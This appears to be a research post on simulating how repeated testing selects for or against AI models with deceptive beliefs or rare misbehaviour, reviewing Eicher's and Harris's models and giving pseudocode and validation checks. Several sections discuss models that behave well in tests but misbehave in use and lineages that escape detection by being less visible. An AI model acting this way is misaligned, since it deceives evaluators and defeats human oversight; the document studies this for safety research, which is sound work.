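Eicher's simulation is the existing one closest to this problem. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has an *alignment signal* (its effect on test scores) and a *true value* (its effect on the world). A belief with a positive signal and a negative value counts as deceptive.

In the simplest version, the program draws signals and values from bell curves with correlation ρ. If ρ is 1, a belief's signal always matches its value, and if ρ is 0, the signal carries no information about the value. The expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 25 per cent when ρ is 0, about 10 per cent when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1.

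The test is a list of questions, each of which activates some of a model's beliefs. The score on a question is the average signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly the question activates each one. A model's fitness, F, is its average score over the questions. The program picks parents for the next generation with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is about 4.5 times as likely to become a parent if β is 15, but only about 1.1 times as likely if β is 1.

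Eicher builds the simulation up in five levels:

| Level | Source of beliefs | Beliefs a question activates | Reproduction | Test and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One bell-shaped cloud | A small random set | Exact copies | Fixed, with ρ and β varied separately |
| 1 | One bell-shaped cloud | A small random set | Exact copies | Fixed, with ρ and β varied together |
| 2 | Three clusters | A small random set | Exact copies | Fixed |
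| 3 | Three clusters | A random set, or beliefs similar to the question | Copies, with or without mutation | Fixed |
| 4 | Three clusters | Sets that differ in coverage and overlap | Copies, with or without mutation | Fixed, or improving over time |

At level 0, the correlation ρ had the largest effect. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the average final true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 per cent to zero. Stronger selection made populations settle faster but hardly changed where they settled.

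The three clusters at level 2 are benign beliefs (average value 0.7, signal 0.7), neutral ones (0.1 and 0.2) and deceptive ones (−0.7 and 0.7). The final ratio of deceptive beliefs was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, and 0.553 when it supplied half. This ratio counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from, so 0.318 is not comparable with the initial 10 per cent, though Eicher calls the increase troubling. Many neutral beliefs could count as deceptive because their average value is barely above zero.

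Mutation at level 3 replaces some of a copy's beliefs with others from the general pool. With β at 15, this mutation raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962, but the average true value stayed slightly negative. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models were getting much better.

At level 4, Eicher tried several remedies and compared each with an unchanged baseline. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change test scores and lowered true value by 0.060. Evaluators who became better at telling good beliefs from bad reduced the deceptive ratio by 0.044, but test scores fell by 0.101. Only combining both remedies with mutation improved true value (by 0.122) and reduced the deceptive ratio (by 0.087) without significantly lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the results don't show whether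 all three parts are necessary.

### Deception without a risk of exposure

Chance enters this simulation mainly through which beliefs a question activates. A deceptive belief has the same positive signal every time, so adding more questions of the same kind can't expose it, but its negative value always counts in full. This is equivalent to a carrier that never misbehaves in tests and does harm constantly in use.

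A small change could add the missing risk. Each time a question activated a deceptive belief, the program would score the belief by its true value with probability p, and by its usual signal otherwise. A typical belief from the deceptive cluster would then score 0.7 − 1.4p on average. Eicher instead suggests having a sufficiently harmful belief cause a catastrophic loss of fitness, but that would penalise models for harm they had never shown, which a behavioural test cannot do.

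Harris's model also omits the risk of exposure. Successors inherit capability and deception independently, and fitness is the sum of the two contributions, f_C + f_D, so more successful deception always brings more copies.

To add a risk, suppose that deceiving evaluators in a share p of episodes adds Gp to fitness, and that a single observed deception in m test episodes removes the program. Its fitness is then

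(1 − p)^m × (f_C + Gp).

The best p would be 1 without the test, but the test makes it zero unless G is more than m times f_C, by the same reasoning that applied to Ofria's organisms. Harris's conclusion that evolution will maximise deception therefore depends heavily on assuming that deception never fails.

### One rate or two?

If a carrier partly recognises tests, the simulation needs one rate of misbehaviour in tests, which determines selection, and another in use, which determines harm. The programmer could set both rates directly, or they could come from an unreliable cue to which the carrier responds with some probability (Arnoldini and colleagues call this "responsive switching").

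*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that repeated evaluation favours variants that are good at appearing safe, so the gap between behaviour in tests and in use widens over the generations. A simulation with a single rate of misbehaviour could not produce this gap, while one with separate rates for tests and use might produce it almost automatically, depending on how mutation links the two rates.

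If mutations change the logarithms of both rates by similar amounts, with correlation r, then selection that lowers the typical test rate tenfold will lower the typical use rate by a factor of about 10^r. When r is 1, the ratio of use rate to test rate stays the same. When r is 0.5, the use rate falls only about threefold, and when r is 0 it does not fall, so the ratio grows tenfold. The paper gives an argument but does not measure r, so a simulation should try several values instead of choosing one that guarantees the result.

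### How the rate changes between generations

A programmer can fix p for all carriers or let each model inherit its parent's p with occasional mutations. A fixed p is suitable for measuring how quickly testing removes carriers with a known rate of misbehaviour, but finding which rates selection favours requires an inherited p.

Mutations should change p on a logarithmic scale. In the bird simulation by Haaland and Botero, a mutation changes the height of a nest by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size work for nests but are far too large for a rate of one in 10,000. About half of all mutations would push p below zero, where the program would have to cut it off, and most of the others would raise it to several per cent. Fewer than one mutation in 100 would produce a rate between zero and one in 1,000, the range that matters most.

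Adding a random amount to the logarithm of p avoids this problem, because a change from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 is then as likely as a change to one in 1,000. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* uses a similar scale for the rate at which simulated cells switch between forms. A mutated cell receives one of 16 possible rates, each five times the one before, starting from 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁰.

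On a logarithmic scale, p can never reach zero, so the program needs a separate way for a model to lose the trait. Mutation on this scale also raises the average rate even when increases and decreases are equally likely, because the increases are larger in absolute terms. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, each one nearly doubles the mean rate but leaves the median unchanged. A programmer who tracked only the mean could mistake this for selection in favour of misbehaviour.

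How mutations change p can greatly affect the result. Nichol and colleagues simulated cells whose genes set the chance of being born as a fast-growing type instead of a slow-growing one. They tried four molecular switches linking the genes to this chance, which started near 50 per cent in each case, and selection always favoured the fast type. The expected number of mutations before the slow type disappeared was about 196 with one switch, 3,400 with another and 68,000 with a third. With the fourth, the slow type never disappeared, because each further mutation brought less benefit until the benefit was too small for selection to act on.

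### How many episodes does one draw decide?

Language models usually choose their words at random in each episode, which suggests that a simulation should draw separately for each episode whether the model misbehaves. But the randomness could also come from training. If the same training recipe sometimes produces a model that commits sabotage and sometimes an honest one, a single draw determines how a model will behave for as long as it is in use. A simulation could even make one draw for a whole lineage, if all the models in it share a component that either has the fault or doesn't.

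The next table shows the results of these choices for a lineage of 100 carriers, each with a p of one in 1,000. Each model goes through 1,000 test episodes and, if it passes, a million episodes of use. A model that draws bad behaviour at the start misbehaves in every episode.

| One draw for each | Chance that a carrier passes | Average acts by a carrier that passes | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
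| Episode | 37% | 1,000 | Practically 0 |
| Model | 99.9% | 0 | Practically 0 |
| Lineage | 99.9% | 0 | 0.1% |

If the simulation draws once per model to decide whether that model misbehaves, one test episode is as informative as 1,000, and a carrier that passes is harmless. Its successors could still be dangerous because they may draw again, so the program must specify whether a successor inherits its parent's state or makes a new draw.

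Carja and Plotkin show that whether individuals share draws can greatly affect the success of a gene for variable states. In their simulation, the gene gained an advantage when each offspring independently kept its parent's state or drew a new one, because individuals in a good state left more offspring, many of which stayed in that state. When all the gene's carriers made the same draw, selection could not favour some carriers over others, and the gene gained an advantage only if offspring nearly always kept their parent's state.

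A simulation must also set what share of a model's copies the developer removes after discovering misbehaviour. Haaland and Botero vary the share of nests that a flood can reach, which they call its scope. In their formula, a lineage that usually replaces itself exactly, but loses everything in 5 per cent of generations, has a long-run growth factor of zero. If one copy in ten survives each time, the factor is 0.1^0.05, or about 0.89. If half survive, it is about 0.97. So a simulation in which discovery always removes every copy will give very different results from one in which a few copies survive.

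### Clustered failures and grading errors

Even with one draw per episode, failures may be concentrated in certain tasks. The program can represent this by drawing each task's failure rate from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The average of these rates is p, and their spread determines the correlation between two attempts at the same task.

Suppose a test runs each of 100 tasks ten times and p is one in 1,000. If the attempts are independent, a carrier passes 37 per cent of the time. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.1, it passes about 50 per cent of the time, and the 1,000 episodes are as informative as about 700 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, it passes about 75 per cent of the time, and the episodes are as informative as about 290 independent ones.

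Grading errors change the chance that an episode is flagged from p to sp + f(1 − p), where s is the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Under a zero-tolerance rule, false alarms don't weaken selection against carriers if graders catch all real misbehaviour. They remove the same share of honest models as of carriers that would otherwise pass, so the ratio of carriers to honest models is still multiplied by (1 − p)^m. But false alarms leave fewer parents. With 1,000 test episodes, 37 per cent of honest models pass if the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, and about one in 23,000 passes if it is one in 100. At the higher rate, a simulated population of 1,000 would usually die out in the first round, so the programmer has to decide what the simulation does when no model passes.

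Carriers may also differ in how visible their misbehaviour is. If so, each needs its own value of s, which its successors can inherit. Halving s protects a lineage about as well as halving p, but does not reduce the harm. A simulation with the same s for every carrier would miss this way of escaping detection.

### Two measures of harm

Eicher adds up the true values of a model's beliefs, which is reasonable if harm accumulates gradually. Harris proves that average usefulness settles at a predictable level if it varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. But his analysis shows that adding up values fails if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a tiny chance of such a program can outweigh everything else, even after nearly the whole population has reached the highest fitness.

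For every released carrier, the program can record both the expected number of harmful acts, Np, and the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − p)^N, without simulating the deployment. But if a catastrophe would end development, the run should stop when one occurs, because later generations would never exist.

### The scoring rule

The scoring rule determines how strongly a rare failure affects selection. Under Eicher's rule, many good episodes can make up for a bad one because a model's score is an average, but under a zero-tolerance rule they can't.

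If honest behaviour scores 0.7, misbehaviour scores −0.7 and p is one in 1,000, a carrier's average score is 0.0014 lower than an honest model's. With β at 15, the odds that a parent is a carrier are multiplied by e^(−15 × 0.0014) each round, a fall of about 2 per cent. A zero-tolerance rule with 100 test episodes cuts the odds by 1 − 0.999^100, or nearly 10 per cent, per round. It would halve them in about seven rounds, compared with 33 under average scoring.

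| Test episodes | Fall in carriers' odds, average scoring | Fall in carriers' odds, zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 99.995% |

Under average scoring, a longer test measures the average more precisely but does not increase the difference between the averages, so adding episodes beyond about 100 has almost no effect on selection. The calculation also assumes that misbehaviour determines the score for the whole episode. If a deceptive belief were one of ten beliefs that each question activated equally, its effect would be only about 0.2 per cent per round.

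If a simulation scored each model by its worst episode and set β to 15, one failure would make a model about a billion times less likely to become a parent. The result would be almost the same as zero tolerance, so a researcher can represent a strict evaluator and still keep Eicher's selection formula.

The strategy that evolves in a biological model also depends strongly on how results combine. In Haaland and Botero's simulations, birds that nested several times in their lives tended to evolve low nests, especially when each flood reached only part of the population. Their other nests could make up for a lost one. When birds nested only once or twice and frequent floods struck everyone, they evolved high nests that were safe from flooding.

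In a laboratory experiment by Beaumont and colleagues, bacteria that switched at random between forms arose and spread. According to the review *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, the experimenters attributed this to two features of their procedure. Their exclusion rule rewarded new forms, and each round started from a small sample of the population, which removed the disadvantage of producing badly adapted types. The review calls the evidence suggestive but not proof. Still, random behaviour in a simulation may likewise reflect the researcher's selection procedure more than the organisms or models being simulated.

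### Populations too small to show selection

If episodes are independent, a simulation can draw each model's total number of failures from a binomial distribution instead of drawing a random number for every episode. This gives exactly the same probabilities. With 1,000 models, 1,000 generations and 1,000 episodes per test, it takes a million draws instead of a billion.

Rounding can also reduce a small probability of misbehaviour to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, which many programs use to save memory, 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 when p is below about three in 100 million. A carrier with a rate of one in 100 million would appear to have no chance of causing harm in a billion episodes, even though it would commit ten harmful acts on average. Using double precision and the standard functions for logarithms of numbers close to 1 and exponentials of numbers close to 0 prevents this.

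The number of models, K, is a more serious limit. In a population made up entirely of carriers, the expected number of failures per generation is K·m·p. When this is below about 1, most generations have no failures at all, and luck in the choice of parents has more effect on the carriers' share than testing does. Carja and Plotkin use a classic formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura for the chance that one new mutant eventually takes over a population. Applied to a carrier with a rate of one in a million and a test of 1,000 episodes, it gives these results:

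| Models (K) | K·m·p | Chance that the carrier takes over | Chance without any testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 4 in a trillion | 0.01% |

With 100 models, testing barely changes the result, so a researcher would need about 85,000 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 0.90 per cent from 1 per cent. Carja and Plotkin used 10,000 runs per setting, which they say was enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2 per cent. Eicher used 50 runs. If carriers took over in none of them, the true chance could still be as high as 6 per cent.

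Experiments with real language models are usually smaller because each run is expensive. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let agents based on six language models adapt their strategies over repeated rounds of competitive bidding, with three independent runs for each combination of model and adaptation method. Three runs may be enough to measure a common behaviour, but if a rare outcome appeared in none of them, its true frequency could be as high as 63 per cent.

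Population size also limits how low an inherited p can evolve. Selection lowers the rate until K·m·p is about 1, and below that chance has more effect than selection. With 1,000 models and 1,000 test episodes each, this limit is about one in a million. If a simulation ends with a rate near the limit, the researcher should repeat it with a larger K before concluding anything about AI models. Bacteria face a related limit. *Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population* reports that when cells were slower to switch at random to a state suited to starvation, the population had to start larger to survive.

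A real developer has the same problem. If it chooses between ten candidate models in each generation and tests each on 1,000 episodes, selection will have little effect on rates below about one in 10,000. A larger K in a simulation makes the effect of selection easier to see, but may make selection look more effective than it would be in practice.

### A minimal specification

The following program uses one draw per episode, separate rates for tests and use, and a choice of scoring rule.

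```
SETTINGS
  K, generations, runs
  m, N             episodes in evaluation and deployment
  s, f             sensitivity and false-alarm rate
  beta, D          selection strength; score lost per flagged episode
  B                extra copies gained by misbehaving every time
  gain, lose       chance that a successor gains or loses the trait
  u, sigma, r      mutation chance, size, and correlation between rates
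  low, high        limits on the rates, e.g. 1e-9 and 0.5

EACH MODEL HAS
  score            test score when it behaves well
  carrier          yes or no
  p_test, p_use    both zero unless it is a carrier

FOR EACH GENERATION
  for each model:
    flag_rate = s * p_test + f * (1 - p_test)
    flags     = Binomial(m, flag_rate)
    if the rule is zero tolerance:
      weight = 0 if flags > 0, otherwise exp(beta * score)
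    if the rule is average scoring:
      weight = exp(beta * (score - D * flags / m))
    weight = weight * (1 + B * p_use)

  if every weight is zero: record "no model passed" and end the run

  choose K parents, with replacement, in proportion to weight
  for each chosen parent, record as harm after release:
    expected acts       = N * p_use
    chance of any act   = -expm1(N * log1p(-p_use))

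  copy each chosen parent once, then for each copy:
    if honest, with chance gain:
      make it a carrier and draw its starting rates
    if a carrier, with chance lose:
      make it honest and set both rates to zero
    if still a carrier, with chance u:
      add Normal(0, sigma) steps with correlation r
        to log10(p_test) and log10(p_use)
      reflect both rates at low and high
```

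A programmer would represent clustered failures by replacing the single binomial draw with a separate draw for each task, using that task's own rate. To represent one draw per model, the program would store each model's state and let successor models inherit it with a chosen probability.

### What to report

Haaland and Botero give nearly everything another researcher would need to repeat their simulation: 5,000 initial individuals, 100 runs for each setting, a mutation chance of one in 1,000, the size and limits of mutations, the number of generations, and the code. For a simulation of rare misbehaviour, a researcher should also report:

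- whether each random draw applies to an episode, a model or a lineage, and whether successors inherit its result
- the starting rates in tests and in use, and the correlation between their mutations
- the number of test episodes, the scoring rule, and the effect of one observed failure on a model's chance of becoming a parent
- the sensitivity and false-alarm rate, including whether they differ between models
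- the value of K·m·p at the lowest rate the conclusions depend on
- both measures of harm, with the length of the deployment
- the spread of results between runs as well as the average, and how many runs ended early or were left out

### Checks against known results

Before running a complicated simulation, a researcher can switch off most of the program and compare its output with exact or approximate formulas. Eicher does this with the arcsine formula for the initial share of deceptive beliefs. The checks below use a zero-tolerance rule and tests of 1,000 episodes with no grading errors. Carriers misbehave at the same rate in tests as in use, and honest models have equal scores.

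| Set-up | Expected result |
|---|---|
| All models are carriers with p = 1 in 1,000, for one round | 36.8% pass |
| One model in 1,000 has a neutral label, and there are no carriers | The label takes over in 0.1% of runs |
| Carriers start with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, without mutation | Survivors of one round average 1 in 1,002 |
| Successors become carriers with chance 1 in 10,000, and p is fixed at 1 in 10,000 | About 0.1% of released models are carriers in the long run |
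| Misbehaving every time would bring 2,000 extra copies, and p can mutate in small steps | p settles near 1 in 2,000 |

The results will not match exactly because of random variation. With 10,000 carriers in the opening check, the share that passes should lie between about 35.8 and 37.7 per cent in 95 per cent of runs. The check with evenly spread rates needs around a million models, because only one in 1,001 survives the round. The check with new carriers needs at least 100,000 models, because a population of 1,000 would contain only one carrier on average and often none.
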